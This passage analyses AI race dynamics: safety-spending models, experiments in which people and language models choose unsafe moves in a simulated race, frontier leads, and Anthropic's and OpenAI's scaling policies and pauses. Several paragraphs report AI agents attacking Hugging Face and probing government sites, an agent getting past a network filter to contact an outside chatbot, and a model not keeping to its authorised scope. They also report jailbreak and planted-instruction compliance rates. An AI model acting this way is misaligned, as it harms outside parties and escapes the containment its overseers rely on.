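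A discount on compute and higher productivity each let a developer buy twice as much performance with the same money. The discount also makes safety research cheaper, whereas higher productivity helps only with performance and gives the developer a stronger system to make safe. The developer's own risk is 7.9 percent with the discount and 10.9 percent with the higher productivity.

At θ = 0, higher productivity leaves the total risk at about 42 percent, while the discount lowers it to 35 percent. A developer that leads because of better algorithms may therefore be more dangerous than one that leads because of more chips, even if both are equally likely to win.

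This comparison leaves out capability a developer has already built. In the model, developers buy all their performance and safety at once, so none starts with a lead. Jensen and colleagues suggest a next step, a model with several periods in which developers could build up technology over time.

Jensen thinks changing the price of compute isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. He suggests in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better, because it would reward safety directly.

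However, requiring labs to spend more on safety can also speed up capability research. In Gan's model, when all three labs have to raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from customer services, which earn them nothing in the model. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, but it would fall to 4 percent if a common rule also set how much compute all the labs could use for capability research.

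## Experiments on whether falling behind leads to unsafe choices

Race models calculate what developers would do if they followed their incentives or copied whoever earned more. Two studies from 2026 observed how players behave in a simple AI race, the first with people and the second with language models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and asked them to play rival technology companies. Players were more likely to act unsafely after their rival had, but the evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker than the title suggests.

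### The game and a sample race

In each round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. The unsafe move also earns more immediately. Two safe players earn 1 unit each per round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If only one player chooses the unsafe move, that player earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6.

A race lasts at least five rounds. It has a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who has gone further wins a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

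At the end of the race, a player that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player was unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, which Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player that loses the race can't suffer a setback, however unsafe it was.

Here is an invented race with a maximum risk of 60 percent:

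| Round | Company A | Company B | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 6 | 6.5 |
| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7 | 7.5 |

B wins by half a step. It chose the unsafe option in three of the six rounds, so it has a 30 percent chance of a setback. If it avoids one, it keeps 109.4 units, so its average payoff is about 77. A keeps the 7.6 units it earned during the race. If A had chosen the unsafe option in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie and each player would have averaged about 41.

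Neither player in this game has a natural advantage, so a player can lead only by making more unsafe choices than the rival. Each extra unsafe choice adds half a step to the lead.

### The two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's attitudes to risk to predict how often they made unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction.

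From the second round on, players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at both risk levels. This is surprising, because a player who won after being unsafe in every round had a 40 percent chance of keeping their earnings at the lower risk level and only a 10 percent chance at the higher one.

To measure attitudes to risk, Domingos and Han first asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to make unsafe choices in the race.

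The researchers added the 10 percent level later, after noticing that many players opened with an unsafe move and then responded to what their rival did. At this level, players chose unsafe moves 64 percent of the time. This was significantly higher than at the other two levels in a simple comparison, but only just (p = 0.049), and the difference wasn't significant in regressions that control for players' characteristics. The three groups also took part on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group at the 10 percent level and 23 percent of the group at the 60 percent level. Differences in how the groups played may therefore have causes other than risk.

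### How players responded to an unsafe rival

After both predictions were rejected, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. They analyzed 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs, leaving out the first round because players had nothing to respond to yet. Such exploratory findings are more likely to be flukes than the results of a planned test.

The main method was a logistic regression, which estimates how each fact about the race changes the odds that a player's next choice is unsafe. A positive coefficient means unsafe choices become more likely, and a coefficient of 0 means no association.

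The rival's last move was the most consistent predictor of a player's choice. When a player had just been safe and the race was roughly level, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). This would raise a 50 percent chance of an unsafe choice to 65 percent.

Leaders appeared to react to the other player's unsafe moves at least as strongly as laggards did. The published coefficients imply an effect of about 0.83 for a player one step ahead and 0.39 for a player one step behind, but the difference is well within the margin of error. This is some of the only direct evidence on whether a laggard's unsafe choices can lower a leader's standards, and it suggests they can. In this game, an unsafe move by the laggard immediately reduces the leader's advantage, so the leader has an obvious reason to match it.

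However, one player's move doesn't necessarily cause the other's. Domingos and Han acknowledge that both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race. Some pairs may also settle into riskier play than others. When the preregistered regression accounts for this by giving each pair its own baseline level of unsafe play, the coefficient on the rival's last move falls to 0.28 and is no longer quite significant (p = 0.057).

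### How players responded to being ahead or behind

The main evidence for the claim in the paper's title is that, when both players had just chosen safely, a player was less likely to choose unsafely the further ahead they were (coefficient of −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). By this estimate, a player with an even chance of choosing unsafely when level would do so about 43 percent of the time when one step ahead and 57 percent when one step behind.

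The association is different after other moves. Adding up the published coefficients gives these values:

| Previous round | Coefficient on a one-step lead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −0.296 |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −0.078 |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +0.170 |
| Both unsafe | +0.205 |

A larger lead therefore doesn't go with safer choices for every player. A player who has just pulled ahead with an unsafe move is, if anything, more likely to make another as its lead grows. The paper doesn't test whether each of the last three values differs from zero, but it does find that the association with a lead depends significantly on whether the player's own previous move was safe or unsafe (p = 0.011).

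The result for two safe players is also fragile, because it is significant only when the regression controls for each player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113). A simpler regression, which assumes that a lead has the same effect after any pair of moves, gives a small positive coefficient, meaning that leading players were slightly less safe.

Even a stronger result would be hard to interpret, because a player can fall behind only if its rival has been unsafe more often. A player responding to a rival's earlier unsafe moves will therefore look like one responding to being behind. A player who expects to lose also has another reason to be unsafe. Losers never suffer a setback, so an unsafe move has no downside for them and earns them an extra 1.4 units whatever the rival does.

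In a later analysis of the same data, *Humans Are More Diverse* found that winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers over the whole race. The rules guarantee a gap in this direction, because a player can only win outright by being unsafe more often than the rival.

In this experiment, when both players had just made safe choices, the one who was behind was somewhat more likely to make an unsafe choice next. The experiment can't establish that being behind caused this, so the data don't support the broader claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

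### Strategies that depend on the rival's last move

Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the game, using the same imitation formula as Han and colleagues. The model has four strategies:

| Strategy | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Always Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Conditionally Safe | Safe | Copies the rival's last move |
| Conditionally Antisocial Safe | Unsafe | Copies the rival's last move |

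When payoffs strongly affect which strategies players copy, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 percent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60 percent and Conditionally Safe at 90 percent. The last two are versions of tit for tat, a well-known strategy in repeated games.

At 10 percent, two players who are always unsafe average a payoff of about 61 units each, compared with 59 for two who are always safe, so they lose nothing by both being unsafe.

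At 60 percent, two Conditionally Safe players stay safe throughout and average 59 each. If one of them switches to opening with an unsafe move and then copying its rival, the two take turns being unsafe. The switcher wins if the race has an odd number of rounds and ties if it has an even number, averaging about 62. At 90 percent, the same switch would reduce its average to about 47, so both players do better by starting safe.

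At 90 percent, a player can even earn more units than the winner by staying behind. A Conditionally Safe player facing an Always Unsafe one is safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards, so it always finishes half a step behind and never risks a setback. It averages 16.6 units, while the winner averages about 12.

Always Safe is not an equilibrium strategy at any of the three levels, because a rival can win by half a step if it makes one unsafe move at the start and then copies the safe player. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, this strategy creates only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

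The model's predictions are much more extreme than people's behaviour. With strong imitation, it predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the 10 percent level, 98 percent at the 60 percent level and 2 percent at the 90 percent level, while the actual rates were 64, 56 and 56 percent. Domingos and Han get a better match by making imitation very weak and letting players try random strategies 5 percent of the time. With imitation this weak, a player copies someone earning 10 units more with a probability of 52.5 percent, which is barely above chance. Much of the improvement therefore comes from added randomness.

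None of the four strategies depends on a player's position in the race. Domingos and Han treat the two conditional strategies as rough substitutes for more complicated responses to the gap. The model helps explain why players might react to an unsafe rival, but it can't test whether falling behind has a separate effect.

### Experiments that set the gap in advance

Experimenters can separate the effect of a player's position from the effect of the player's character by deciding who starts ahead. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that did this with 94 people and 470 patent races. The first player to reach 16 points won a prize of 20 units. In each round, players could advance by 0, 1 or 2 points at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8 units, and both got a bonus point if both invested. Players started level, two points apart or four points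 apart, and everyone took turns starting ahead and behind.

Players chose to advance by about 1.7 points per round when level, 1.5 when ahead and 0.9 when behind. Those who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. Followers therefore tended to ease off, as patent-race models predict, although many kept investing in positions where in theory they should have stopped. However, Kassab and Xie also describe a 2002 experiment by Zizzo in which leaders invested no more than followers.

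Players in the patent race don't choose between safe and unsafe options, so the game measures their effort but not how careful they are. Catching up is also expensive, which gives players who are behind a reason to give up. In Domingos and Han's game, by contrast, the faster option pays more in every round.

In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2008) had people choose between a safe and a risky strategy in a two-person contest. The players' choices mostly fitted a model in which risk-taking depends on how far ahead the leader is and on how closely the two players' risky outcomes are correlated.

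### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the race. Most were small, inexpensive versions. Each model played both companies in 30 two-player races, which the researchers compared with the records of 340 people from the earlier experiment.

To find out what each group's choices depended on, the researchers trained a separate program for each group to predict a player's next move from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap, the maximum risk and the round number. The last two columns of the table show how much each program's predictions depended on the rival's last move and on the gap.

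| Player | Unsafe choices, first five rounds | Weight on rival's last move | Weight on gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| **People** | **56%** | **48%** | **14%** |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

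Players with similar average rates of unsafe choices can behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe almost as often as people were, but its rival's last move did little to predict what it would do next. The weights also have to be interpreted carefully. For example, Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. Because it played against a copy of itself, its rival's last move mostly reflected the level of risk.

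For people, the rival's last move had more than three times as much weight as the gap, which fits the regression results. But the program for people scored only 54 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, so much of what people did had little to do with any of the five facts.

People also varied far more than the models did. Pham and colleagues grouped races with similar sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People's races included all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 race followed one of two.

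### Races with more than two companies

The researchers ran another 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. More competitors did not steadily make either model less safe:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

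These figures don't isolate the effect of competition, because adding a company also changes the payoffs in each round and makes the instructions longer. The researchers also ran only ten races for each model at each combination of group size and risk.

With ordinary instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20 percent of the time when it was first or tied for first and 33 percent when it was last. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 84 and 87 percent. The GPT-5-nano results seem to support the idea that laggards take more risks, but GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely differed by position.

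The pattern for GPT-5-nano reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks. The model was then unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect, because a player that has been unsafe more often is more likely to be in front, which is also a problem in the human experiment.

Instructions had a much larger effect than position. The researchers changed the executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks in five of the seven models, and unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points.

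It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The same model never chose unsafe development when the game was about technology, but it did up to about a third of the time when the same rules were given with a different story. A model's choices may reflect the wording of the task more than its incentives.

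### From short games to companies

Both studies show how players behave in a race of about nine rounds, while a developer makes choices over years, with boards, investors, customers and regulators involved. A person playing for £2 also has no reputation to protect and no staff who might object to an unsafe decision.

The kind of risk is an even bigger difference. In this game, a setback harms only a player who wins or ties, so a reckless laggard that loses endangers nobody, including itself. A real company can have a serious accident while in second place, and that possibility might make it more careful than the players were. If the accident would harm everyone, a leader would also have to consider the danger from its rival. Neither experiment includes shared risk, so neither can test Polborn's prediction that everyone will match the most reckless developer.

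Players also see their rival's every move, progress and accumulated risk, whereas companies know much less about each other's precautions. Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, among other measures, to reduce the pressure to match unsafe behaviour. In their game, though, players can react to an unsafe move only because they can see it. Transparency can therefore make players more cautious or more reckless, depending on what they see.

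The largest gap in the evidence is that no player in either study started ahead, had more money or could develop faster than its rival while being equally safe. A company with a lead built on better research might behave very differently from a player that got ahead by taking risks. Researchers could test this by giving one randomly chosen player a head start, as Kassab and Xie did, in a race with safe and unsafe options. They could also let a setback hit both players, to see whether a leader still matches an unsafe laggard.

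Role-playing exercises include more of the politics of a real race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which competition leads technology firms to ignore or minimise safety, especially when governments don't intervene. These exercises have no control group, so they can't show how the same players would have acted with a wider lead or no rival.

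Evidence from firms suggests that learning about rivals doesn't always prompt a company to catch up. For *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment within a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. They told half the firms how many competitors had adopted AI and robotics, which most firms had substantially underestimated. The information led firms to plan more use of robotics but had no significant effect on their plans for AI. These firms were deciding whether to use AI, not how carefully to build it, so the result is better evidence about the pressure to keep up than about safety.

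## Frontier developers in 2025 and 2026: how large the leads are and what companies do about rivals

The players in these experiments could see exactly how far ahead or behind they were. AI companies have to estimate this from test scores, and recent scores show that leads are short and the leader often changes. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules that let their precautions depend on what rivals do. But most of their pauses in 2026 had other causes, such as an incident or a failed internal test.

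### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the top-scoring model has changed 17 times, and the median leader has kept its place for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 kept it longest, for just over three months.

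A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models by replacing that model with a better one, so these figures may understate how long companies' leads last.

Epoch AI also estimates how far some groups of models trail others. It measures the lag as the time since a leading model first reached the trailing model's current score. Anyone can download and modify open-weight models, while the developers of closed models keep control of them.

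| Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, overall, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, overall, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese behind American, overall, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag of open-weight models hardly differs between its earlier figure and its figure for 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts American models six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and the leading American companies a few months apart. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between the two countries is close to his.

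A lag in months measures how long ago the leader reached the laggard's current level, not how long the laggard needs to catch up. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. By then, as yaroslavvb (2026) points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was at 60. GLM's developer, Z.ai, was still nine points behind, and how long it needs to close that gap depends on how fast it improves. Open models may also be further behind on private tests than on public ones, which developers can prepare for.

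The lag in cybersecurity matters more for safety than the overall lag, because companies consider cyber capability one of the most dangerous skills a model can have. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability, with the right tools, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download a model at the same level around March 2027. Defenders would have about half a year from the announcement to prepare.

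### Why a ranking can miss the leader's best model

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test, so they can understate the lead of a company that holds a model back. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In October, Amodei wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the technology blog Tech Trenches.

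Suppose a leader finishes a model in February and releases it in June, while a rival finishes an equally good model in May and releases it at once. The ranking shows the rival a month ahead, although the leader was three months ahead. A developer that delays a release for safety reasons therefore looks weaker than it is. Its rivals may conclude that the race is closer than it is and take more risks, as the United States did when it overestimated the Soviet missile programme.

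Outsiders can learn a little about unreleased models from company documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes notes on its coverage of such models. But the true gap between two companies depends on what each has kept private, which the other doesn't know.

### Anthropic's promise to pause if it has a clear lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and added others that depend on competitors.

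The main ones apply to "highly capable" models. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. What Anthropic promises depends on who else has such a model or will soon have one:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
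| There is strong evidence that every competitor with one can make that argument | Delay until it reduces risk at least as much as those competitors |
| A competitor has one and can't make that argument | No commitment to delay |

In the first commitment, Anthropic promises to use its lead for safety, as the leader does in the 2013 model, but reserves the right to stop doing so once the lead is gone.

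Anthropic's reason for the change is closer to Polborn's model. It argues that if one company paused while careless rivals continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Polborn's players match a reckless rival because they want to win, whereas Anthropic presents staying near the front as a way to make AI safer. When the policy took effect, Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

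GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* mentions another justification for the change. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold could require very expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Attaching fewer automatic consequences to a threshold could make the company's risk assessments more honest.

Critics saw the change as the loss of an important safeguard. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who takes significant responsibility for the change replied that the company had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic gave the impression that it was bound to pause unilaterally. Some critics answered that the earlier policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have made it explicitly conditional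 on what rivals did from the start.

The lead condition will probably be hard to meet. Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but models usually hold the lead for only weeks, and competitors don't reveal everything they have. The second condition is also demanding, because one careless company with a highly capable model would prevent it from applying. When neither condition holds, the policy relies on disclosure and oversight. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish an analysis of how its rivals compare. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the decision.

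In an April 2026 update to its policy, Anthropic made explicit that it can still pause when the policy doesn't require it. In the July version, it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases its commitments don't cover. These provisions allow the company to be careful in a close race, but leave the decision to its managers.

### OpenAI's rule for a careless rival

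OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company lower its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When it announced the framework, OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risks had really changed and judging that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective.

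Suppose OpenAI takes precautions of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rival releases a dangerous system with precautions of 0.5. OpenAI could lower its precautions but would have to keep them above 0.5. In Polborn's model, it would lower them to 0.5. If every developer followed OpenAI's rule, no developer could use it to justify taking fewer precautions than the least careful one. But a single laggard without such a rule could still lead the others to lower their precautions most of the way to its level.

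How much the condition about overall risk constrains OpenAI depends on how the risks from different developers combine, which OpenAI judges for itself. If several developers can each cause a disaster, a second poorly protected system adds to the danger, so OpenAI shouldn't be able to meet the condition. If the least careful developer alone determines the risk, as in Polborn's model, OpenAI can lower its precautions without adding risk as long as they stay above the rival's, so the condition is easy to meet.

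The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it. Fortune (2025) reported objections and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, as one of the critics. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the more general complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company with wide discretion over its ordinary requirements may never need a special clause to relax them.

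Anthropic's strictest promise depends on a wide lead, but OpenAI's exception applies after a rival's unsafe release, whether that rival is ahead or behind. A lagging developer can therefore trigger the exception without threatening to overtake OpenAI, provided it counts as a frontier developer and its system is dangerous enough.

Other companies have also tied their precautions to what rivals do. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, made the link less directly, by basing its thresholds on threats that a model would "uniquely enable". A model that added nothing to what rivals had already made possible would therefore not cross them.

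### OpenAI's pauses after incidents

OpenAI became stricter in 2026 after problems with its own systems. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also started rewriting its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring that used about 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

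A second, broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models whenever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

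Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described holding back the model and pausing training as ways to gain time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

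OpenAI paused just after learning that its containment was weaker than it had thought. Its position relative to its rivals hadn't suddenly improved in those weeks, so a lead doesn't explain the timing of these decisions, though being near the front may have made the pauses easier. Public attention probably mattered as well, since the July attack harmed another company and OpenAI couldn't deal with it privately.

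Most race models leave out warnings from smaller accidents, because a disaster ends the game. In reality, a smaller accident can show developers that the danger is greater than they believed while they still have time to respond. A developer may then become more careful even though neither its lead nor its rivals' behaviour has changed.

### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first of these on its own. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide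 slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, regardless of what its rivals did. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage of training, in which a model develops its basic capabilities. He also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

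Anthropic was using the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei says that nothing had gone wrong to prompt the pause and that Anthropic had no credible concern that anything had. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median model stays at the top of the Epoch index.

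The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks of progress. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller research runs during the delay, which Amodei acknowledges will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic had also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

Outside pressure is a possible explanation. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay, and Tech Trenches argues that the company gave up little by making the announcement and improved its image. The blog also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. However, it accepts that the company probably did change its schedule. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month,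 and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. In the same filing, the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

The Mythos delay earlier in the year is still the best evidence that a lead can encourage caution, because Amodei said that Anthropic gave up part of a lead. But the lead explains why the company was able to wait better than it explains why the company wanted to. The November delay is harder to explain with a lead, since Amodei justified it by the standard of safety the company wanted and described the race as close. The November delay fits the 2013 model only if Anthropic thought it could wait six weeks without losing its position, or cared little about who was ahead.

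That last possibility is hard to reconcile with some of the company's other statements. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. They include Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", its $500 billion in computing deals, and the large amount of computing power it uses to speed up AI research. Amodei responded by listing decisions that had cost the company money or slowed it down, including the Mythos delay.

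Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy weakens the argument that safety requires being in first place. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers leads others to copy it. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that, as Amodei admits, a company can do this from second place or when tied for first. thezvi also worries that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and considers Anthropic's best practices far from adequate.

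### Whether rivals slowed down too

As in Gan's model, a careful company achieves much more if its rivals slow down too. OpenAI responded to Amodei's second essay within hours. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Anthropic and OpenAI were both calling for restraint, but OpenAI's earlier pauses can't have been a response to Anthropic's November delay.

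Google seems to have continued at its usual pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, claims that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Even if this is accurate, work on those models began much earlier, so their release is weak evidence of whether Google will react to a delay announced on 30 November.

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. He wants the US Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work. A law would address the main weakness of a voluntary delay by binding all American rivals, but it wouldn't apply to Chinese developers.

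### Do lagging developers have weaker safeguards?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies (xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) all received a D or lower. The three companies with the highest grades also had the models that most often led capability rankings.

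With only eight companies, this pattern could have many causes:

- **Country.** Three of the five low-scoring companies are Chinese and operate under different laws and expectations about disclosure. The other two are American, so country can't be the whole explanation.
- **Open weights.** Most of the low-scoring companies had released models that anyone could download. Users can remove the safeguards from such models, and the developer can't monitor what they do.
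- **Age.** xAI and DeepSeek were both founded in 2023 and have had less time to build safety teams. Meta had worked on AI for a decade and still scored poorly.
- **Size.** Meta and Alibaba are much larger than Anthropic, so a shortage of money doesn't explain their grades.

The index also rewards companies for publishing their policies, which isn't the same as having safe models. Its grades are more useful for comparing what companies disclose and promise than for estimating the chance that one of them will cause a disaster.

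Government tests measure safeguards more directly. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents based on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

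The difference is large, but the evidence covers only one lagging developer and comes from a government that regards China as a rival. It also doesn't show that DeepSeek had weaker safeguards because it was behind. The company may have spent less on safety to catch up, as a race model would predict, or it may have had different priorities from the start. A better test would follow one company as it gained or lost ground and check whether its precautions changed. Useful cases would be Meta, which has moved between open and closed models, and xAI, which started late and caught up quickly.

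Harm also depends on how capable a developer's models are, not only on its safeguards. The most serious known incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked outside organisations involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the highest-scoring companies. More capable agents need stronger containment, so a leader can take more precautions than a laggard and still create more danger. Leaders may also detect and report more of their incidents. If Epoch's estimates are right, less careful developers will have models with similar skills within months, and the safeguards at those developers will then matter more.

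### The case for and against widening the lead

If leads are only a few months long, slowing its rivals is one way to give the leader more time. Amodei supports this approach. According to saanyaojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, he wants democratic countries to coordinate on AI development, safety standards, chip access and export controls. Export controls on advanced chips limit how much computing power Chinese developers can buy.

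Gan's assumption that quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace of progress gives a rough idea of what controls could achieve. Suppose a rival is seven months behind and controls cut its computing power to a quarter, which halves its pace. If the leader continued at full speed, within a year its lead would grow from seven months to 13. The leader could instead halve its own pace without losing ground and have twice as long to make each advance safe.

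The controls improve safety only if the leader chooses the second option. In the 2013 model, a wider lead makes the leader more careful, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes the leader less willing to wait. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead is one attempt to settle that choice in advance, but it applies only to Anthropic, and only until Anthropic decides it no longer has a significant lead.

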